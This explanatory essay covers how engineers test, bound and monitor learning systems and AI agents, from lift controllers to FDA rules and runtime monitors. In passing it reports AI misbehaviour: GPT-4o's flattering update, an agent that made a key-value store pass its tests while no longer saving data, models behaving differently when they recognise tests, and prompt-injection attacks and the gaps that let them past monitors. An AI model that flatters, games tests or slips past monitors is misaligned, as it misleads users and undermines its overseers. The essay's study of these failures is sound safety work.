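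An engineer can copy the weights of a network that is still learning and test the copy like any frozen network. The results stay valid until the weights next change. A controller that updates once a night could wait for test results before using its new weights, but one that updates after every journey could not.

### A hundred experiments a day

Suppose the controller of the ten-floor building makes 2,000 decisions a day, each time sending either the nearest lift or the lift with the fewest stops ahead of it. It records the average wait under each option. In 95% of decisions it picks the option that has done better so far, and in the other 5% it picks at random. That makes 100 exploratory choices a day, about 50 of which are the worse option.

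If the wait is 20 seconds longer on average with the worse option, exploration adds 50 × 20 = 1,000 seconds of waiting a day, or half a second per decision. It also gives the controller about 50 new measurements a day of an option it would otherwise not use. Without them, the controller might never detect that a conference had made that option the better one.

Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret. After *T* decisions, it is

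*R*(*T*) = Σ (*w*(*a*<sub>t</sub>) − *w*<sub>best</sub>)

where *w*(*a*<sub>t</sub>) is the average wait for the option chosen at decision *t*, *w*<sub>best</sub> is the average for the better option, and the sum runs over all *T* decisions. With constant exploration, regret grows by 1,000 seconds every day. The programmer can reduce it by making the controller explore in each of the first 100 decisions and then with probability 100/*t* at decision *t*. It then makes about 990 exploratory choices in the first year instead of 36,500. With suitable settings, a schedule like this comes with a proof that regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of *T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

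The proof limits the expected total but guarantees nothing about any single decision. Ninety waits that are each 20 seconds too long add as much to the total as one that is half an hour too long. The theorem could therefore hold even if the executive in Matthias's example missed his meeting.

The proof also assumes that the average wait for each option stays the same, but Matthias wants the controller to keep learning because traffic changes. By the end of the first year, the controller would try the neglected option only about once a week, so a one-week conference could be over before the controller detected the change in traffic. Guarantees for changing conditions exist, but they are weaker and depend on how much the conditions change.

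### Limiting what the learner may try

Matthias describes a "mistake" in a learning system as just the machine's exploration of possible solutions. Some exploration is harmless. Both dispatch options only choose which lift answers a call, so neither can break rule D. Matthias also imagines a robot pet whose designers let it experiment with behaviour that could hurt people. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child.

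Designers may not know in advance which settings are safe. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, a method that starts from a setting known to be safe and extends the range of known safe settings step by step. Suppose the lift controller adjusts how long a lift waits on the ground floor for more passengers, and the longest wait of the day must not exceed 180 seconds.

1. The engineers supply a safe starting point, a holding time of 10 seconds. Measurements there show that the longest wait is at most 130 seconds.
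2. They also supply a limit on how quickly things can get worse. Each extra second of holding adds at most 5 seconds to the longest wait, so a holding time of 20 seconds gives at most 130 + 10 × 5 = 180 seconds.
3. The controller may now try anything from 10 to 20 seconds. It favours uncertain settings that might turn out best or might extend the safe range.
4. If measurements at 20 seconds show a longest wait of at most 150 seconds, the controller may go up to 26 seconds, because 150 + 6 × 5 = 180.

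Because the measurements are noisy, the method guarantees only with a chosen high probability that no trial breaks the limit. The guarantee also depends on the engineers having supplied correct information. If each extra second of holding actually added 8 seconds to the wait, the trial at 20 seconds could produce a wait of 210 seconds. The method assumes that a setting measured as safe yesterday is still safe today, which may not be true if there is a conference. The controller may never find an excellent setting if reaching it means crossing a range it can't show to be safe.

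Matthias is therefore right that a learner will sometimes choose badly, but its designers can limit how badly if their assumptions hold. A runtime monitor can add protection by blocking forbidden commands, whatever the learner has learned.

### Relearning to fly a damaged aircraft

Researchers have proposed flight controllers that, when a part such as an aileron fails, learn to fly the aircraft with the parts that still work. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, point out that such software is still deterministic. They think the difficulty is showing that the learning settles on a good answer fast enough and stays stable.

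Nearly all the learning rules they consider have the form

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × error

where *K* is the learning gain. In the simplest case, with a single quantity and exact measurements, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*. With *K* = 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. With *K* = 2.5, it becomes −15, then 22.5, and keeps growing. This learner is provably stable for any *K* between 0 and 2. But real controllers typically have dozens of parameters and noisy sensors, and Jacklin and colleagues know of no general way to guarantee that learning will finish in a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics. In flight, a few seconds may be all there is.

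Learning can also go wrong when the controller is flying well, because its commands then hardly change and the remaining variation in the sensor readings is mostly noise. The learning algorithm may then estimate that the controls have almost no effect. Engineers can add small disturbances to the commands (a form of exploration) or switch the learning off at times, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very difficult to verify.

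An older technique, gain scheduling, offers some adaptation without learning. Engineers work out good settings in advance for various speeds and altitudes, and the flight computer selects the ones that fit the aircraft's current speed and altitude. A lift manufacturer could similarly test one frozen controller for ordinary days and another for conferences. This weakens Matthias's claim that the lifts can work optimally only if they never stop learning, although it works only for situations that somebody foresaw.

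### Checking each change before using it

If a system must learn in use, it can check each new version of itself before using it. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) presents such a procedure for agents that evolve their plans while they work. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows for the actions that lead from one to the next. In the paper's running example, one rover on another planet collects samples, a second carries them, and a lander receives them.

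Before release, a model checker verifies the plans against chosen properties, such as "Never delete a user's file". Whenever an agent later changes an arrow or its condition, the checker runs again. If the new plan breaks a property, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or a repair.

With several agents, these checks can take too long, so Gordon looked for changes that can never break a given class of properties. In the lift example, a plan permits a set of action sequences, and deleting an arrow can only remove some of them. If every sequence in the old plan kept rule D, every sequence in the new one does too, so nobody needs to check rule D again. But deleting the only arrow that leads to the tenth floor breaks rule S.

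For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what each change could affect. In her experiments, one of them was, at best, half a billion times faster than checking everything from scratch.

Gordon's method preserves chosen properties while the plan keeps changing, and Matthias doesn't allow for this possibility. The method needs an explicit plan and precisely written properties, so it couldn't ensure that the lifts "adapt well". A verification tool might give similar protection to a small neural network that learns overnight, by checking its new weights before the network uses them the next morning.

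### The FDA's change plans

Regulators of medical software can rarely ask for proofs like Gordon's, because nobody can specify in pixels what every tumour looks like. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's current guidance for AI devices, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

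Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the guidance's previous version, states that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). They did not test it on any patient whose data they had used in training. They also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

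A fixed reference matters when software is updated many times. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, sensitivity could drop by 0.01 ten times in a row without any single update looking bad. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares every version with the same reference. In one trial, a sepsis prediction program's sensitivity fell from the reference of 0.723 to 0.702. This was above the trial's minimum of 0.66, but the drop exceeded the permitted 0.015, so the system referred the update for clinical review.

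Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The 2024 guidance explicitly covered devices that update themselves automatically, and StarFish Medical says the 2025 version does too. Even so, Afdideh and colleagues write that manufacturers generally lock the AI devices they sell and validate any later change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* also notes that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying.

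A locked device can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. Afdideh and colleagues tested an alarm that compares new patients' data with older data. With batches of at least 500 patients, it detected every switch from one hospital to another and raised no false alarms. But it checks only the model's input data, so it could miss a change in how those measurements relate to patients' health.

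### Language models with frozen weights

Most language models also have frozen weights between releases, so they don't learn from conversations as Matthias's lifts learn from traffic. But a model's answer depends on all the text it receives, and the surrounding software may add notes from earlier conversations, search results and the developer's instructions. The same question can therefore get a different answer next month even if the weights haven't changed, and a test with an empty memory may not show how the model responds to a user with a year of stored notes.

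New releases can also change behaviour in ways that the developer's tests miss. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but had done harm together. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also reported some evidence that ChatGPT's memory could make the flattery worse.

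The update had scored well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI could go back to the previous version. The developer of a system that changed after every conversation could do that only if it had saved earlier copies.

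Regulators have only begun to deal with such products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that, as of June 2026, the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. In August the agency published a discussion paper, which sets no requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways the FDA expects these devices to change, including new models, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

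Many of these products rely on another company's model, and The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* warns that the supplier may update it after the device is on sale. The device could then behave differently even if the manufacturer hasn't changed its own software. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model and repeating its tests before moving to a new one. Memory is harder to control this way, because it differs between users and can change with every conversation. The developer can test the model with a range of invented memories, or restrict what the software may store, but can't repeat the tests every time a user mentions something new.

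## How much testing would be enough?

When nobody can prove that a program is safe, its developers have to estimate how often it will fail. Even a deterministic program seems to fail at random, because its inputs come from outside and nobody knows when one of them will trigger a fault. Suppose a lift controller mishandles a fraction *p* of all journeys. The developers don't know *p*, but they can put an upper limit on it by testing.

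### The rule of three

If the journeys are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* journeys without a failure, the engineers can work out how large *p* would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

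*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 journeys without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one journey in 1,000 fails. If one journey fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 4,700 journeys in total to make the same claim.

The rule also works for hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

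Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that one catastrophic failure per billion hours is probably the most often quoted limit for civil aircraft. This target isn't extravagant, because a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The requirement exempts software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider this exemption unreasonable because engineers put numbers on every other risk.

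### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single test machine would run for more than a million years before the program first failed, and 10,000 machines running at once would still take 114 years.

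They examined two ways to save time. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

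The second way is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that rate saves no time. A person or a program also has to judge every answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. If she starts with no knowledge of the program and sees it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, her probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

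*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 1% chance of surviving the next 99,000. She would need a billion failure-free hours to give it even a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

Both papers were about software written by hand, so the problem is much older than modern neural networks. They don't imply that such software is unreliable, because a program may be extremely reliable even if no one can show it beforehand. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

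### What other evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a program before she tests it, and Littlewood and Strigini considered how much this could help. If she can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, she essentially has to believe that before she starts.

Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If all *n* of a company's earlier products met their target, and the assessor has no other information, her probability that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth falls short. Even this figure depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

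Another approach is redundancy, such as having two teams write separate versions of a program. If each version fails in one hour out of 100,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Experiments have found a much smaller benefit, partly because different teams tend to find the same inputs difficult.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. Proof now comes fairly close to this for the seL4 kernel. For learned software, proof is available only for small networks and narrow properties, so it can rarely give an assessor the strong prior belief they would need.

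### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

The target for a driverless car is less demanding, because human drivers have many more fatal accidents than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate was as high as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than the human rate.

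At that time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whether or not its car was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
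| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures come from the company, but it uses methods from its peer-reviewed papers. In the first paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. A later study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

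The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo compares its injury rate with a human rate that includes an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. Serious crashes are rarer, but the difference is large. Waymo had about three, and human drivers would have had about 58.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, even though the fleet has driven almost 275 million miles. That distance would be enough only if nobody had died, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The national rate would predict only three deaths over that distance. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from one city in Arizona in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when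 it replaced the other driver.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that cars were safe before their release. Waymo's record doesn't contradict this, because Waymo gathered much of its evidence while carrying passengers. The record also combines many software versions. At five million miles a week, a new version would need about a year to drive 275 million miles, so Waymo assesses each version by other methods before releasing it.

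### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that the oracle catches every failure. Different kinds of software break different assumptions.

A hand-written program can break the first one. Suppose a lift controller counts hundredths of a second since it was switched on, and the counter overflows at 2<sup>31</sup>, after about 248 days. An engineer tests 1,000 controllers for 240 days each and sees no failure in 5.76 million hours. By the rule of three, she can claim a failure rate below one in 1.9 million hours, yet every controller will fail eight days later unless somebody restarts it. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes over time, the tester has to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission, which takes even more testing.

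Agents can also break the assumption that trials are independent. A BDI agent's plan may fail only because of an earlier step, such as leaving the bicycle at the office, so a trial has to be a complete run rather than a single action. The 1,200 OpenAI agents shared messages, so one agent's discovery could change what all the others did, and their runs were not independent trials.

Evolved programs need fresh tests because selection has favoured programs that pass the old ones, as GenProg's faulty patches did. If a programmer uses 3,000 simulated journeys as the fitness function, a perfect score on them doesn't show that fewer than one in 1,000 new journeys will fail.

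The reliability of any software depends on the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert results from one environment to another. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had come from Ariane 4. A logic program can give the right answer to one form of query and the wrong answer to another. Neural networks are especially vulnerable, because a change of hospital or camera can affect their answers in ways that nobody can predict by reading the weights. A language model that recognises tests can behave differently in use, even if the test questions are realistic.

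Any change to the software, however small, also weakens the old evidence, which is a particular problem for systems that learn in use.

The oracle is least reliable for neural networks and language models. If it misses half of all failures, the limit after *n* clean trials doubles to 6/*n*. If it misses a whole type of failure, no number of trials will put a limit on that type.

### When one in ten million happens 100 times a day

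Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of ten million. A developer who tests it with 10,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If the model then receives a billion queries a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. If the developer sees none in the test, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 3,333, which would allow up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day. To conclude that the rate is probably below one in ten million, they would need to test 30 million answers and find none that were dangerous.

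Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from far fewer queries. An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. They instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it, which may be small but not zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the sample:

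1. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. They fit a straight line and extend it to the rarer queries that a larger number of users would send.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> for the worst query in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup> for the worst in 100,000. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries and seen none with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer can therefore expect one with a 1-in-10 chance among 100,000 queries.

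Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The average error across all forecasts was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of them must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

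They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Tests of the method have been limited. No forecast went beyond 1,000 times the sample size. For a sample of 1,000 queries, that limit is a million queries, which a service with a billion queries a day receives in under a minute and a half. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for larger numbers, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. Because the line depends on only ten scores, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their wording in response to what the model refuses.

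Estimating a single elicitation probability can also take a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by checking partly written answers and spending more of it on those that seem to be heading towards the harmful result. This makes it easier to estimate how dangerous a known query is, but the developer still has to guess which queries people will send.

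## Can an unpredictable part be kept within known limits?

Engineers can limit the effects of a learned component's failures even when nobody can show that it fails rarely enough. They can put a simple program between the component and the machinery to block dangerous commands. If the component produces something people can inspect before use, such as a program, engineers can also check that output instead of trusting the component.

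### Taking over while there is still time

Lui Sha described the best-known guard of this type, called Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller with good performance runs the machine most of the time, and a switch can replace it with a simple controller that engineers have verified. According to Sha in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the switch rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others, because engineers often can't tell whether a complex controller's command is the right one.

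The switch has to act early. Suppose a lift travels at up to 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can reduce its speed by 1 metre per second every second. Stopping from full speed takes

2<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 1) = 2 metres.

If the switch checks the lift ten times a second, the lift can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. To prevent a crash at full speed, the simple controller therefore has to take over as soon as less than 2.2 metres of the shaft remains.

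Like the proof of rule D, the safety proof uses an invariant. Here the invariant is that the lift is recoverable, meaning that the simple controller can still stop it in time. The lift starts out recoverable. The switch accepts a command only if the lift will still be recoverable at the next check, and otherwise the simple controller stops it. The lift therefore never hits the top, however the complex controller works. That controller could be a neural network or even a person. One of Sha's examples is a patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump.

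Sha lists three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple controller or the switch, the simple controller must run on time, and it must still work under every fault the engineers assumed could happen. For example, if worn brakes slow the lift only half as quickly, it needs 4 metres to stop, so the simple controller takes over too late at 2.2 metres.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses methods that had been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

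### An interlock for the lifts

Suppose a neural network now decides which lift answers each call in the ten-floor building. It sends its proposals to an interlock, a small verified program that is the only one able to operate the motors and doors. The interlock consists of the four instructions from the earlier proof, so it starts a motor only if the door is shut and opens a door only if the motor is off. Rule D holds whatever the network proposes, even if its weights change every night. The proof still assumes that the door sensors work and that nothing interrupts an instruction between its check and its action.

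The interlock can't enforce rule S, because it can only refuse commands, and the network might never send a lift to the tenth floor. The owner needs a fallback that can send commands itself. A simple controller could take over once any call has waited two minutes and run a lift up and down the building, stopping at every floor with a call. A full round trip covers 18 floors. If each takes at most 10 seconds, including the stop, the lift reaches every call within another three minutes. No call then waits longer than five minutes, provided the lift works and nobody holds the doors open. A learning system can therefore come with the kind of guarantee that Matthias's executive on the 34th floor needed.

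Goal W remains out of reach. The fallback keeps the average wait below five minutes, but the owner wants it much shorter, and whether it gets that short depends on the network's choices and the traffic. The owner could let the fallback take over sooner, but then the fallback would be in control more often and the building would benefit less from the network.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

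A shield guards a reinforcement learner in a similar way, but a computer works out which actions to block. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers supply a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. An algorithm then finds the actions after which the learner could no longer be guaranteed to avoid breaking the rule.

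Suppose a lift runs on a battery during a power cut. It uses one unit of charge per floor, can recharge only on floor 1, and must never run flat anywhere else. From floor *f*, it needs *f* − 1 units to get back. Going up a floor uses one unit and adds one to the number needed to return, so the shield allows it only if the lift has at least *f* + 1 units. If the lift is on floor 5 with 5 units, the shield blocks the move to floor 6, even though the lift would not run flat until it had come back down to floor 2.

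The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it can guard a network that nobody understands. In the experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If a crowded lift uses two units of battery charge per floor and the model assumes one, the shield may let the battery run out.

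### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as send an email or run a program. A monitor can check each call against a set of rules before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing these rules, each of which specifies an event, a condition and a response. One rule applies when a household robot is about to pour a liquid. If the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, the monitor stops the robot. A robot told to pour water onto a laptop can still fill the mug and find the laptop, but the monitor stops it before it pours.

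Some checks detect a problem too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent is out collecting a parcel, an alarm in the eleventh minute is of little use. ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold. Like Simplex, it acts early, but it relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

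Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent may be allowed to read a secret file and to send emails, but not to email the secret. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that come with today's agents are mostly simple rules, while policies that span several steps require reasoning over the agent's history. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whole runs, for example to confirm that a required step came before an action.

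Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). FORGE records which events may have influenced which others. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced the email. The influence can pass through any number of steps, so the rule works like the definition of a path through the corridors.

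FORGE was tested on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which the agent may read text containing an attacker's instructions. The table shows these results alongside those for household agents.

| Monitor | Harmful behaviour | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fell to 0% in all ten hazard categories, from as much as 79% | Fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| ProbGuard, prompting the agent again | Fell by 65% | Fell by about 20% |
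| FORGE, checking the origin of each action | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| FORGE, with stricter rules on untrusted text | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.6% | Fell from 83.7% to 33.2% |

The last two rows show how large a sacrifice the final fraction of a percent can require. When ProbGuard stopped the agent instead of prompting it again, it could also cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

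A monitor can also improve an agent's work if it explains why it blocked an action. With FORGE, the share of airline customer-service tasks that agents got right in all four attempts rose from 58% to 67% on one set of tasks. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may keep repeating a blocked call if nothing tells it what to do instead, so its monitor suggests a permitted next step. If a company's manual requires a distance check before any booking, MENTOR blocks a booking made before the check and proposes the check. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is outstanding, up to a preset number of calls. This resembles the fallback for rule S, except that the agent still has to do the work.

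How much MENTOR helped depended on the model and the tasks. On banking tasks, a small Llama 3.1 model went from completing 0% of tasks correctly in all five attempts to 76%, and a stronger Qwen model went from 82% to 90%. On other tasks, the monitor's written advice sometimes did little for the Llama model. Anand and colleagues found that such advice works best for stronger models, which can act on it. But on retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 23% to 26%, which could easily be chance. So even when a monitor enforces its rules on every call, the agent can still often fail at its tasks.

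### What a monitor can see

These results depend on somebody knowing the danger beforehand. The AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code, but people had written them from the test's own descriptions of the risks. When a language model wrote the rules instead, with a tenth of the cases as examples, the rules caught 87% of the risky code. Model-written rules prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios, while human-written rules prevented them in all eight.

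A monitor works best when the harm is a specific action that has to pass through it. In one of FORGE's tests, agents researching drug side effects had to get approval before reading a government database. The monitor cut unapproved reads across 15 runs from 40 to zero, and all 15 answers were correct with or without it. Enforcing such a rule doesn't require understanding the agent's reasons, and neither does restricting network access. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that blocking outgoing connections and access to working passwords would have contained the attack on Hugging Face.

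Harmful text is much harder to block. FORGE didn't check the agent's final written answer, and every attack that still succeeded did so through that answer. MENTOR also checks only tool calls. A developer can add a second language model to judge the text, but that model is also a learned component without a complete specification.

A monitor can also receive false information. MENTOR uses a language model to turn written tool results into facts that its rules can use, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. And some harms involve no forbidden action. A dispatcher that makes people on the upper floors wait four minutes every morning breaks neither rule D nor the five-minute limit. The owner could detect this by comparing waits between floors, but only if he thought to do so.

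### Checking the product instead of the producer

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In Sha's example, a fast program that nobody has verified sorts a list. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that each item is in order with the next. For a million items, this takes 999,999 comparisons. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, which could take about 500 billion comparisons. The final list is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. The ban on deleting items matters because GenProg's repair of one sorting program made it return an empty list.

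A language model can similarly write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, then tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether the model understood the proof or found it by luck. A false proof fails, and only the time spent on it is lost. Having models write proofs could greatly reduce the heavy labour that the proofs of seL4 and CompCert required.

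In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on thousands of formal specifications. The models produced programs that passed the proof check for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The rates were 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which usually requires the author to supply more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are only roughly comparable, and today's models would probably do better. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but in practice a developer would have to write them.

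### What a correct proof leaves open

Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that remain after a correct proof. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what they specify. The model gap lies between the real world and the conditions the proof or test assumes. In their example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, which saves data under names and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and the new version passed every test but no longer saved the data. The test data was predictable, so the store regenerated it on request. Nobody had specified that a store must keep what users give it, and real users' data is not predictable.

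Developers can also wrongly assume that a system is isolated from the outside world. Krentsel and colleagues cite a set of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models were told they had no internet access. In three of those runs, the models reached the real systems of three organisations because the test environment was misconfigured.

More reviewers won't necessarily help, because they may rely on the same incomplete specification. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. If someone adds detail to a model, the more detailed model must also be checked. They recommend treating code from agents as possibly compromised, releasing it gradually, and monitoring the assumptions behind it. Their argument doesn't apply to tightly limited cases such as an 8-bit adder, which has only 65,536 pairs of inputs and a specification that can state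 the right result for each. Checking every pair would settle whether its arithmetic is right, but not how much power it uses or how it behaves when hot.

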